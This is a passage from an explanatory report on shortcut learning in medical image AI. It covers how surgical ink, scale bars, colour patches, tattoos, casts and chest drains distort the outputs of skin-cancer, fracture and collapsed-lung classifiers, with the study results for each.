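The small number of melanomas is a more serious limit. Each one changes the measured sensitivity by more than four percentage points. Although the system detected every melanoma in the images with ink, its true sensitivity on such images could be as low as 85.7%, which would mean missing one melanoma in seven. The experiment shows convincingly that ink caused false alarms, but it is too small to rule out that ink sometimes makes the system miss a melanoma.

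Most of the patients had fair skin. Purple ink stands out less on dark skin, so it might have a smaller or different effect there. The study also used only one dye, so black and red pens would need separate tests.

### Scale bars

A scale in the picture helps a dermatologist judge a lesion's size. Some dermoscopes have a built-in scale, which Whybrew recommends including in the shot. Clinics can also use a ruler, which NHS Lothian suggests placing next to the lesion where appropriate.

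Scale bars are also much more common than ink, at least in the images researchers share. Wegley and colleagues found scale bars in 3,445 of the 25,331 images they examined, or about 14%, and ink in 621, or about 2.5%. A program that mistook scale bars for a sign of cancer would have many more chances to go wrong than one that mistook ink for it.

The Heidelberg group tested this on the same 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to pictures that had none. They made six sets with different bars and kept one without, for a total of 910 pictures.

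Without a scale bar, Moleanalyzer pro classified 94 of the 107 nevi as benign and flagged 20 of the 23 melanomas. Two of the six bars caused no significant loss of specificity. The other four reduced it from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%. With the mildest of these four, the system classified 47 nevi as benign, which was about as bad as with the ink. With the worst, it flagged every nevus, which would mean 980 false alarms in the clinic with 980 nevi.

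Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7% with all six scale bars. With the worst bar, the program called every nevus malignant but still missed at least one melanoma. A bar that added the same amount to every score could not have caused this, because the melanomas would still have scored higher than the nevi. Two bars reduced the AUC significantly, one of them to 0.520, so the program ranked melanomas above nevi at close to chance level. Ink had left the ranking mostly intact, but with the worst bars, changing the threshold would not have fixed the results.

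The scale bars were added digitally, but they probably resemble real ones more closely than digital ink resembles real ink. A scale on a dermoscope's glass is in focus, has straight edges and sits in the same place in every picture, so a computer can copy it easily. If the result holds for real scale bars, a clinic could change its false alarm rate just by buying a different dermoscope.

The program's answers for pictures without ink or a scale bar had also changed since the ink study. By 2021 its training set had grown to more than 150,000 images, and it classified four more nevi as benign than before and missed two more melanomas. The differences are small, but they suggest that an update can change which mistakes a program makes, even on lesions it has already assessed.

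### Turning the camera or taking the picture again

Some change in the score is unavoidable because no two photographs of a mole are identical. The effect of ink or a scale bar is easier to judge when compared with this ordinary variation.

In 2026 the Heidelberg hospital published a test of Moleanalyzer pro, which by then was certified under the European Union's newer medical device rules. For *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis against variations*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 pictures of 385 lesions from 233 patients. For each lesion, they rotated the camera a quarter turn at a time and zoomed in to a magnification of 30 or 40. On the first picture of each lesion, the program flagged 91.9% of the 74 malignant lesions and cleared 87.8% of the 311 benign ones.

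Between pictures of the same lesion, the score moved by 0.102 on average and the answer changed in 7.5% of cases. Simple repeat pictures agreed best. Zimmermann and colleagues call the overall result high robustness, and it compares well with the error rate of up to 22% in Maria Wei's tests of other skin cancer models, although the two tests used different lesions and measures. The same rate of changed answers would be more serious in a service like DERM's, where a "benign" answer can take the patient off the urgent pathway. Zimmermann's team concludes that programs like this should support a doctor's decision and not be used alone.

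Ink raised the average score for nevi by 0.38, so the average change per nevus, ignoring direction, must have been at least 0.38. That is nearly four times the change between ordinary repeat pictures.

The direction of a change in score matters more than its size. Ordinary variation probably pushes some scores up and others down, so a doctor who takes three pictures and gets 0.35, 0.60 and 0.40 can see that the scores are unreliable. Three pictures of a nevus with ink beside it could all score about 0.90, and a doctor would naturally read that agreement as a sign of reliability. Repeating the photograph is a good way to catch errors caused by a shaky hand, but it is poor at catching errors caused by a mark that appears in every picture.

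Ordinary variation between images affects research models too, not just one product. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, Maron and colleagues trained three widely used CNN designs to tell melanomas from nevi, then tested them on two collections with several images of each lesion. One collection contained images that a computer had rotated and zoomed, and the other contained real repeat photographs. All three designs changed some of their answers in both collections.

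The same group's *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* starts with images of 319 biopsied lesions, 194 of them melanomas. It adds copies that imitate poor-quality images, and others with slight changes to test whether a model's answer stays the same. All four CNN designs tested were susceptible to both. The researchers published the images but withheld the diagnoses, so developers must submit their models' answers for scoring and can't adjust the models to match the diagnoses.

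### Whether newer versions still make the mistake

FotoFinder, the company that makes Moleanalyzer pro, now tells doctors not to use the score on pictures like those in the ink study. Its manual for version 6.1 (FotoFinder, 2024) rules out lesions with "contaminations or markings (e.g. tattoos)" within 30 mm. A surgical mark close enough to appear in a dermoscopic picture would usually fall inside that distance. The manual also rules out hairy areas, lesions narrower than 2 mm or wider than 20 mm, and patients with darker skin, because the training images covered only the three lightest of the six standard skin types.

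These instructions reduce the risk if doctors follow them, but they don't show how the program would score an inked mole today. They also leave the decision to the doctor. The manual lists as "foreseeable misuse" a physician requesting a score for an unsuitable picture, such as one with a visible tattoo, so the software presumably doesn't refuse every such request.

The manual is less clear about scales. FotoFinder lists the scale-bar study among the research on its website, so the company knows of the result. Yet the manual's list of unsuitable pictures does not mention scales by name, and another chapter explains how to use a lens with a scale on its glass tube, with long lines 1 mm apart and short lines every 0.5 mm. Doctors can use that scale to calibrate the software by hand. The manual says to treat the AI score "with reservations" for pictures calibrated this way, but it does not connect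 the warning to the scale itself, so a doctor could read it carefully and still leave the scale in view.

FotoFinder also offers a heat map that, according to its *Moleanalyzer pro* product page, can help a doctor see whether artefacts may have influenced the score. The map shows the areas that mattered most to the score in red and those that mattered least in blue. A red patch over an ink mark would be a useful warning, subject to the weakness that *CAMEO* exposed. But the map comes only with the online version of the score, so clinics that run the program on their own computers do not have it. Where it is available, the doctor still has to open it and know what to look for.

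Recent tests of the product did not examine skin markings. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the camera. Miller and colleagues tested version 3.4.1.0 on 373 lesions that Australian doctors had found suspicious enough to biopsy. The program flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions, a specificity of 53.7%. That specificity is not much better than the Heidelberg figure with ink, but there are likely reasons for the poor result other than markings. Every benign lesion had already looked suspicious to an experienced doctor, and three-quarters of the melanomas were still confined to the top layer of the skin, where they can be harder to recognise.

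No published study seems to have repeated the ink experiment on a later version, even though FotoFinder had reached version 6.2 by 2025. The larger training set may have weakened the link between ink and melanoma, or strengthened it by including more inked melanomas. Nearly all the evidence on how ink and scale bars affect this product comes from one hospital, and Winkler co-wrote all three Heidelberg studies. The hospital could repeat the experiment without new patients by submitting the original 390 pictures to the current version and counting how many of the 107 nevi it labels benign.

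## Why a harmless object can count as evidence

A model can learn to treat ink on the skin as a sign of cancer, even though it isn't one, if the ink appears mostly in training images of cancer. Training rewards a model only for matching the labels, and a model that uses an object found mostly beside one diagnosis will match them more often than a model that ignores it.

### How a sticker becomes a cue

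In this invented example, a developer collects 500 images of melanomas and 500 of nevi. An irregular border, a real but imperfect sign of melanoma, appears in 400 of the melanomas and 100 of the nevi. One clinic that supplied many of the nevi puts a round blue sticker beside each mole it photographs, so stickers appear in 250 nevus images but only five melanoma images.

The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly after every few images. If a nevus with a sticker scores too high, the algorithm makes everything in that image count a little less towards "melanoma", including the skin, the pigment and the sticker. Normal skin appears in images of both nevi and melanomas, so its adjustments largely cancel out, while those for the sticker add up because nearly all of them go in the same direction.

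The trained model behaves roughly as if it followed the second rule in the table. The last column shows what happens when a new clinic puts the same stickers beside 100 melanomas.

| Rule | Correct in training, of 1,000 | Melanomas found at the new clinic, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant if the border is irregular | 800 | 80 |
| Benign if there is a sticker, otherwise judge by the border | 846 | 0 |

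In training, using the sticker as evidence makes the model right about 50 nevi with irregular borders that it would otherwise get wrong, and wrong about four melanomas that it would otherwise get right. Accuracy would improve by a similar amount on held-out images from the same clinics, so the developer would probably choose this model, even though it later misses every melanoma.

In the same counts, an irregular border is four times as common among the melanomas as among the nevi, so it multiplies the odds of melanoma by four. A sticker is 50 times as common among the nevi, so it divides the odds by 50. A melanoma with an irregular border scores about 0.89 without a sticker and 0.07 with one. If no melanoma had a sticker, the data would set no limit on how much weight a model could give the sticker, and only settings such as the length of training would.

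A cue can be present in the data without a model using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, distinguishes a spurious correlation, which exists in the images, from a shortcut, which a model relies on. To demonstrate a shortcut, researchers have to change the object, break its link with the diagnosis or compare the same tissue under different imaging conditions.

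### Coloured patches and missed cancers

The ISIC archive, a widely used public collection of skin images, contains a real version of the sticker. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from it for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. Coloured oval patches, which they describe as colour calibration charts, appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and none of the malignant ones. *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, by Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, traces the patches to a study of moles in children, who rarely get melanoma.

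Nauta's team used 80% of the images to train the final layers of VGG16, a standard CNN. These layers turn the patterns detected by the model's filters into a diagnosis. The filters had already been trained on other pictures, and the team left them unchanged. The model therefore probably didn't have to learn how to detect a coloured patch, only which diagnosis to associate with one. The team classified an image as malignant if the model gave it a score above 0.4.

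The researchers first removed the patches from benign test images, using a second model to fill the gaps with artificial skin. Scores rose in 99.7% of these images, by 0.268 on average, and the classification changed from benign to malignant in 21.1%. To check whether the artificial skin was responsible, they also filled random ovals in images that had no patch. Most of those scores barely changed, and the rest fell more often than they rose.

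The researchers then inserted patches into malignant test images, excluding any where the patch overlapped the lesion. The model had flagged about 320 of the remaining 361 images as malignant, but with patches it flagged 69. Its sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, and 69.5% of its answers changed. Filling the same areas with artificial skin did not cause such large drops, so the model was misled by the patches themselves rather than by the loss of the skin beneath them.

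The harmless patch made cancers look benign, whereas the ink in Heidelberg made benign moles look malignant. Missing a cancer is more dangerous wherever a benign result ends the investigation. The direction of the error depends on which diagnosis the object accompanied in training. These patches were digital alterations, but a flat area of colour is easy to copy realistically, and a clinic could photograph a colour chart beside an undiagnosed lesion.

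The patches also made the model look better than it was. Its specificity was 75.0% on the whole test set but 53.7% without the patch images. The patches don't explain all of that difference, because specificity on those images was still 78.8% after the researchers painted the patches out. The children's moles were probably easier to recognise as benign.

*Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* reports that its CNNs also used the coloured disks in early experiments, so the researchers cropped the images by hand before continuing.

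### Diagnosis with the lesion covered

A coloured patch is easy to see once someone looks for it. To find out whether skin images contain other cues, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) hid the lesion in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They trained and tested a CNN on versions of the same images with less and less medical information. In one set of tests, all the images came from the ISIC archive. In another, they trained the CNN on ISIC images and tested it on images from an atlas for teaching dermatologists.

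| What remained visible | AUC, ISIC images | AUC, teaching atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Skin and the lesion's outline | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Skin around a black box that hid the outline | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Skin around a larger box, usually covering at least 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

With completely black images the AUC fell to 0.5, as expected. The model with the largest boxes did better than 157 German dermatologists, who had scored 0.67 on a separate set of 100 uncovered images. This comparison is imperfect because the dermatologists judged different lesions and had not trained on images from the same collection.

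The experiment shows that the margins of the images contain cues to the diagnosis, but not that a model relies on them when the lesion is visible, because each model trained only on images with the lesion covered. Some of the cues may also be legitimate. Skin around a lesion can show age or sun damage, and very large lesions needed larger boxes, so the boxes did not completely hide lesion size.

In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) replaced everything outside the lesion or box with the same average background. For ISIC images with the largest boxes, the AUC fell from 0.711 to 0.598, so much of the information had been in the visible margin. The position or size of the box may account for the rest. With the whole lesion visible, the same change reduced the AUC only from 0.863 to 0.815, so the background still helps the model, but much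 less than the covered-lesion results might suggest.

The team also labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand in 3,466 images, including ink, rulers, hair and patches. None correlated strongly with malignancy. Bissoto and his co-authors suggest that a model may combine many weak cues or, more likely, use differences in equipment and procedure that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites a similar finding, that models can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it.

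### Testing for influence without changing the image

Reimers and colleagues looked for cues used by models that were given the complete image. They tested 23 outputs: those of nine melanoma classifiers and six classifiers for seborrheic keratosis (a benign, wart-like growth), plus eight diagnoses from a group of models working together. For each output, they asked whether a feature was related to the score among images with the same diagnosis. For example, if nevi with patches scored 0.10 on average and nevi without them scored 0.30, the diagnosis could not explain the difference, so the model would have to be using the patch or something associated with it.

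The researchers applied three statistical tests and counted a feature as used if at least two agreed. By that standard, 22 of the 23 outputs used the patches, 20 used the patient's age and four used the patient's sex. Skin colour influenced two of the nine melanoma classifiers, all six keratosis classifiers and six of the eight diagnoses from the group. Only six of the 23 outputs used the number of colours in the lesion, which dermatologists count when assessing a possible melanoma.

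The team checked how often the method raised false alarms by trying it on four features with little or no medical meaning, such as the handwritten digit that a lesion's outline most resembled. Only two of the 92 results were positive, so the findings for patches and age are unlikely to be flukes. But the method can't separate the effect of a patch from that of the child's skin that usually surrounds it, as Nauta's insertion test can. Age is also reasonable for a model to use, because dermatologists consider it too. The skin colour result is the hardest to interpret, because Reimers and colleagues estimated colour from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the corner of each image, where lighting could be mistaken for pigment.

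### Why ink is harder to explain

Unlike the patches, which were severely imbalanced, ink appears at nearly the same rate on melanomas (2.4%) and nevi (2.3%) in the public archive. A model that learned only from those proportions would multiply the odds of melanoma by about 1.04 when it detected ink. That would raise a score of 0.16 to 0.17, whereas inked nevi in Heidelberg averaged 0.54. The imbalance that Winkler and colleagues suspected could still exist in the product's training images, but these were not public, so nobody outside the company can count how many contain ink.

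Balanced totals can also conceal an imbalance. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 nevi, purple ink appears on 20 melanomas and three nevi, and black ink appears on four other melanomas and 20 other nevi. The totals are almost equal, at 24 and 23, but purple ink still multiplies the odds of melanoma by nearly seven.

Comparing melanomas only with nevi can also miss an imbalance. In *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto (2024) points out that pen marks in the training images for a 2019 ISIC competition were more common beside basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, a sun-damaged patch that can become cancerous. He cites results from Combalia and colleagues in which the competing models recognised 70% of melanomas on average, but only 53% of those with pen marks. The marked melanomas may have been harder to recognise anyway, and nobody photographed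 them without the ink to check. If the ink was responsible, its effect would depend on the model's task. A model that names the disease could mistake an inked melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma, while one that only separates malignant from benign could learn from the same images to associate ink with cancer, and then flag an inked nevus.

The effect of ink might instead depend on other features of the picture. For example, ink might resemble a blue-white veil only when it lies beside brown pigment. Bissoto and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of confusion in 2020, when they looked at which images their CNN treated as similar. The CNN responded to oval outlines and did not separate those made by ink from those made by gel bubbles, dark corners or the border of a large lesion.

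The third possibility is that the object is unfamiliar to the model. If an object rarely appears in the training images, the model has little chance to learn that it doesn't matter, and its score may change for no medical reason. Nauta and colleagues trained a second model on images with the patches painted out, so it couldn't learn to link patches with benign moles. Inserting patches still changed its answer on 33.5% of the malignant images, and the researchers suggest unfamiliarity as the cause. Scores fell in 93.4% of the images, so even a consistent shift in one direction doesn't prove that a model learned a link between the object and a diagnosis.

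Retraining the model with ink equally common beside every diagnosis would not show which explanation is right. It would remove an imbalance, but it would also make ink familiar and help the model learn to tell ink from disease. The tests below would separate the explanations better.

| Test | If the cause is hidden imbalance | If ink interacts with the mole's features | If ink is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
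| Train again without any inked images | Ink stops raising scores | Ink still raises scores | Ink still changes scores, perhaps more than before |
| Draw the same shape in a colour absent from training | Little effect | Weaker effect if the colour doesn't resemble disease | As strong as purple ink, or stronger |
| Draw on bare skin with no mole | Scores rise | Little effect | Scores change unpredictably |

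More than one explanation could be true, so the results might be mixed. Good evidence already shows that a large enough imbalance can severely degrade a model's performance. In 2020 Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets", in which artefacts accompanied one diagnosis in training and the opposite diagnosis in testing. One CNN had an AUC of 0.526 and another had an AUC of 0.447, worse than guessing. Because the imbalance was deliberate and extreme, the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it caused the Heidelberg result.

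Generated images could make such tests easier, since a computer can change one feature of a lesion and keep the rest. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) examines this approach with a generator trained on 584 melanomas and 8,760 benign images. The melanomas included all 85 that the researchers later used to test classifiers, so the generator might produce less convincing changes to lesions outside its training data. The images were only 128 pixels wide, which is small for a test of fine pen lines.

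### Newer and larger models

Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a model trained on a very large collection before developers adapt it to a particular diagnosis. A larger collection can give the model more examples of rare objects, but it won't remove a cue that accompanies the same diagnosis across many hospitals. One such cue is a chest drain, a tube inserted to release air from around a collapsed lung, so it often appears in X-rays of patients whose condition doctors have already found and treated.

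Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, tested MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 probes, which are small classifiers, at successive depths of the part of the model that processes images. In detecting collapsed lungs, the last probe reached an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. Confidence rose late in the network, as it had in earlier experiments where researchers added a red square to images as an artificial shortcut.

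These are signs of a shortcut, but not strong ones. The gap is small, and the researchers did not add or remove drains. Some of their drain labels were also wrong. Another model had labelled the images of patients without a collapsed lung, and of five images the team checked by eye, three were marked "no drain" but contained one.

*RoentMod* (2025) argues that a model that looks for many conditions at once can also treat one condition, or a general sign of serious illness, as evidence of another. An X-ray taken with the patient lying down, for instance, often means the patient is very ill. The paper describes a tool that makes realistic changes to real chest X-rays, and its results indicate that leading models of this type may use shortcuts.

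A large model can store information that its diagnosis barely depends on, so the problem is easy to overstate. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports an experiment with UNI, a foundation model for microscope slides. A classifier could identify the source hospital from UNI's features with an AUC of 0.948. After a researcher suppressed that information, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

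Other researchers are trying to find the parts of a model that use a shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for them in a vision transformer, a newer design than the CNN. Its attention heads are components that relate distant parts of an image to one another. The paper focuses on annotations in chest X-rays. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents for part of the search. Each agent receives pictures showing what activates one internal feature of a model for collapsed lungs, then scores the feature from 0 (real evidence of the disease) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue). The instructions list drains, electrodes, pacemakers, image borders and the patient's position as spurious cues. This could speed up the search for visible objects, but an agent judging a marked structure might well miss a slight difference between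 two cameras.

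## Tattoos, scars, dressings and medical devices on the body

Kügler and colleagues, who painted dots beside moles, suggested that a tattoo, bruise, scar, scab or covering patch might also mislead a model, but they tested only the dots. Other researchers have since measured how casts and chest drains affect a model's output. The published evidence on tattoos and scars concerns human readers, and there seems to be no evidence on several everyday items.

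| Item | Error it could cause | Evidence about models |
|---|---|---|
| Tattoo | False alarm or missed disease | No known test; studies of human readers only |
| Cosmetics | False alarm or missed disease | No known test |
| Scar with a regrown mole | False alarm | No known test; reports from human readers only |
| Bruise or scab | False alarm or missed disease | No known test |
| Plaster or patch beside a lesion | Depends on the training images | Tests with digital patches |
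| Cast | Mainly false alarms | Tests of research models and commercial products |
| Chest drain | False alarm with a drain, missed disease without one | Several tests |
| Metal plate or screw | Missed fracture nearby | One indirect result |
| Electrode, pacemaker or jewellery | False alarm or missed disease | No known separate test |

### Tattoos and cosmetics

Tattoo pigment sits in the dermis, the layer beneath the skin's surface, so unlike surgical ink, it can't be wiped off. If a tattoo crosses a mole (nevus), the camera records both pigments together. *Dermoscopic changes of tattoos over melanocytic nevi* (Watanabe, Dantas and Bonamigo, 2024) examined 485 tattoos on 112 patients at a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Of these, 82 lay over at least one nevus, covering 194 nevi in total.

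Tattoo ink hid part of the mole's pattern in 44.3% of the moles and all of it in 21.1%. If a completely hidden mole became a melanoma, neither a dermatologist nor a model could see the change in its pattern. Ink could also imitate disease. In 16.5% of the moles, it produced a blue veil, a warning sign of melanoma that people also confuse with surgical ink. It also formed dots or larger round globules, or made the mole's own pigment look denser. In eight moles, red ink looked like inflamed skin.

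Watanabe and colleagues could usually tell which features came from the ink. They could see the whole tattoo, but a dermoscopic picture may be too narrow to show that a blue area beside a mole is part of a larger design.

No published study seems to have tested a classifier on moles inside tattoos. From the Heidelberg results with purple surgical ink, it is reasonable to guess that blue and purple tattoos would cause false alarms, but tattoo ink lies deeper in the skin than surgical ink, comes in many more colours and often covers the mole itself. The Brazilian team photographed the moles with FotoFinder equipment but studied only what people could see.

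A good test would compare the same moles before and after tattooing, and suitable photographs may already exist. *Tattoo ink complicates melanoma diagnosis and staging, doctors warn* (Silva, 2025) reports that dermatologists in Poland recommend whole-body dermoscopy with a video camera before and after a tattoo. A clinic that follows this advice could run both sets of images through a classifier, as Winkler and colleagues did with surgical ink.

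Published cases show what could make melanoma on tattooed skin difficult for a model to detect. Brusasco, Spagnolini and colleagues (2025), in *Melanoma Arising in Tattoos*, collected 45 melanomas on tattooed skin, including two from their own patients. One patient had a suspicious mole in a tattoo of Munch's *The Scream*, where dark blue-green ink made dermoscopy difficult. He hesitated to have surgery because it would damage the tattoo. The doctors then used a confocal microscope, which shows individual cells in living skin, and found signs of cancer. The other patient had fainter black ink over part of the mole, and ordinary dermoscopy was enough to raise suspicion.

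Thirty-four of the 37 tattoos with a recorded colour were black or blue. Black is also the most common tattoo colour, so this doesn't prove that dark ink is especially good at hiding melanoma. Thirty-six of the 40 melanomas with a known depth had grown beyond the top layer of the skin. Late diagnosis could explain this, but doctors may also be more likely to publish advanced cases.

Tattoo ink hides some signs of skin cancer more than others. Reis, Cardoso and Oliveira (2026), in *Challenges of dermoscopic assessment of basal cell carcinoma on tattooed skin*, describe five basal cell carcinomas in which ink often obscured the usual pigment patterns, but the blood vessels and shiny white areas were easier to see. However, none of the tumours had the tree-like vessels typical of this cancer, and all had a mixture of vessel shapes that doctors associate more with melanomas that have little pigment.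 A classifier that names the disease might therefore detect an abnormality but misdiagnose it. Five patients are too few to show how often this would happen.

Silva reports that tattoo pigment also often collects in nearby lymph nodes, where doctors can mistake it for melanoma that has spread. An AI system that examines slices of lymph node could make the same mistake, but there seems to be no published test of this. Some inks contain metals, which could in principle distort an MRI scan or show up on a mammogram. No study seems to have measured the effect of tattoo pigment on AI that reads either kind of image.

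There is even less research on cosmetics. Foundation could lighten a mole and blur its border, which might lead to a missed melanoma, while glitter or an oily cream could create bright spots. The instruction to remove make-up before using a skin-check app is sensible, but no published experiment seems to show how much make-up changes the app's score.

### Scars, bruises and scabs

If a surgeon removes only part of a mole, the remaining cells can produce new pigment in the scar. dermoscopedia's *Recurrent / persistent nevi* gives "pseudomelanoma" as another name for the result. DermNet shows an irregular dark patch that grew in the middle of a surgical scar. Under the dermoscope, it has uneven pigment at the edges, shapeless areas and clustered dots. It looked worrying, but the biopsy showed it was benign.

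A dermatologist can ask whether anyone has operated on that spot and look for the earlier laboratory report, although according to dermoscopedia one isn't always available. A model such as DERM, which analyses only the image, cannot use the patient's answer or the report. It might recognise the pale, smooth scar around the pigment and take it into account, but only if its training images included enough benign moles that had regrown. Otherwise, it seems likely to raise a false alarm.

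Nobody seems to have published a test of image AI on moles that have regrown in a scar. The nearest result is in Dermatology Times' *Deep Learning Tool Differentiates Keloids From Malignant Lesions Without Dermoscopy*, which reports a CNN that separated keloids, which are thick raised scars, from other lesions with an AUC of 0.996. A CNN can therefore learn to recognise some scars, at least in a small set of images. But the task was to tell a scar from a cancer, whereas a patient with a regrown mole has a scar and a mole in the same place.

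No study seems to have tested bruises or scabs directly, either. A bruise adds purple, brown or yellow areas that a model could mistake for pigment or a blue veil. Because bruises fade, a clinic could photograph a mole near a bruise, photograph it again a few weeks later, and compare the model's scores. A scab is harder to study because it covers the lesion, and the skin underneath may have changed by the time it falls off.

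### Dressings and casts

A plaster can hide a mole or, if placed beside it, add a patch of flat colour and two straight edges to the image. Nobody appears to have tested real plasters, but the closest evidence comes from Nauta and colleagues, whose model had learned to link coloured patches with benign moles. When they inserted digital copies of those patches into images of cancers, the model missed most of the cancers. An ordinary beige plaster might have no effect on the same model. It might also have the opposite effect on a model trained on images from a hospital where nurses put plasters on biopsy sites, causing it to classify benign moles as cancer.

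Casts are better understood because children with broken wrists have follow-up X-rays while still wearing them. Plaster and fibreglass absorb some of the X-rays and add their own texture, which can obscure a thin fracture line. In *Enhancing automated fracture detection in paediatric wrist X-rays*, Norris, Carrion and colleagues (2026) trained four fracture detectors of the same type, each on the same 10,162 cast-free images but a different number of images with casts. They tested all four on 3,043 other images, 886 of which showed a cast.

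The detector draws a box around each suspected fracture. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with an expert's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The table reports mean average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more of the fractures and draws fewer false boxes. For the last column, the researchers used an image generator to remove the casts from the images before testing.

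| Cast images in training | Score on original images | Score after digital cast removal |
|---|---|---|
| 4,045 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| 2,022 | 0.936 | 0.919 |
| 1,011 | 0.922 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 0.823 | 0.858 |

The detector trained without cast images did much worse than the others. It also had fewer training images, but that explains little of the gap, because adding the first 1,011 cast images raised the score by 0.099 and adding another 3,034 raised it by only 0.019. The fractures were evidently still visible through many of the casts, and the detector did worse mainly because its training images included no casts.

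Digitally removing the casts helped only that detector. It made the other three perform worse overall, probably because the generator blurred or altered some of the bone. An earlier team found that digitally removing splints improved fracture detection in adults. Norris and colleagues note that such an improvement may only show that the detector's training images lacked splints, not that the edited images show the bone more clearly.

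The score combines missed fractures with false ones, so it doesn't show which kind of error a cast causes. Results from commercial products suggest that casts cause false alarms. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, a review, describes a test of AZMed's Rayvolve on 2,549 children at one French hospital. Sensitivity was similar with a cast (95.3%) and without (93.9%), but specificity was 30.0% with a cast and 89.5% without. At those rates, the product would wrongly flag 70 of every 100 unbroken limbs in casts, compared with about 10 of every 100 without. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the review gives the specificity gap as 50.9 percentage points, but its own figures differ by 59.5.

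According to *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection*, the fracture detection product SmartUrgences had a specificity of 54.5% in patients with a cast and 95.5% in those without.

A cast could cause false alarms because its folds and edges look like fracture lines, or because the model has learned that casts usually accompany fractures. Together, the Rayvolve figures and the reported accuracy imply that about 81% of the X-rays with a cast showed a fracture, compared with about 27% of those without. For X-rays with a cast, a model that ignored the bone and always answered "fracture" would be right about four times out of five. The figures don't show whether Rayvolve uses this shortcut, and the number of unbroken limbs in casts may have been small.

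Some developers avoid the problem by excluding images with casts. *A generalizable large-scale foundation model for musculoskeletal radiographs* (2026) tests fracture detection on 9,924 cases from the same public collection of children's wrists that Norris and colleagues used, but includes only first examinations without a cast. This is a fair test for new injuries, but it doesn't show how the model would perform when a child returns in a cast.

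### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, it can appear as a faint line where the edge of the lung has pulled away from the ribs. The tube inserted to drain the air is usually much easier to see, so a model can come to rely on the tube instead of the line.

A radiologist reviewing a model's mistakes on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed had no drain. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues then labelled the drains in the test images and found them in 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung. The model, a copy of a CNN called CheXNet, had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

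Other teams found similar gaps. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that models did better on X-rays with drains in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, another public collection. In Munich, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues tested several algorithms, including two prototypes from a team with members at the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers, on X-rays of patients lying on their backs (*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, 2021).

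| Study and model | AUC, all patients | AUC, with a drain | AUC, without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, copy of CheXNet | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, model trained on 24,000 images | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, Algorithm 1 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, Algorithm 2 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

These gaps understate the problem because many patients without a collapsed lung had no drain either. It is harder to tell an untreated patient with a collapsed lung from one whose lung has re-expanded but who still has a tube. Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues, in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence*, found that algorithms trained on public data completely lost their ability to make this distinction.

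Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) report figures for CheXNet in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*. Their Munich images included 1,476 with a collapsed lung on one side and 4,782 without. They grouped the collapsed lungs by the width of the gap between lung and chest wall.

| Width of the gap | AUC, collapsed lung without a tube against healthy controls with a tube |
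|---|---|
| Less than 1 cm | 0.593 |
| 1 to 2 cm | 0.483 |
| More than 2 cm | 0.550 |

Even with a gap of more than 2 cm, the model did little better than chance. When the researchers reversed the comparison, with tubes in the patients with collapsed lungs and none in the controls, the AUC was 0.801 to 0.875. The size of the collapse can't explain the difference, because a similar share of patients in each of the three size groups had a tube (72% to 76%).

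The evidence on drains is less direct than for ink on moles, because nobody X-rayed the same patients with and without a drain while their lungs stayed the same. Doing so would mean delaying treatment and exposing them to extra radiation. Patients with drains may differ in other visible ways, such as having more monitoring equipment. Some of the controls with tubes may also have had a little air left around the lung that no radiologist could see, which would make the model look worse than it was. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fall to chance level. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a model's confidence in a collapsed lung was consistently higher when a drain was present, in men and women and in two collections of X-rays. In one of those collections, where the labels allowed the comparison, this was true even of patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

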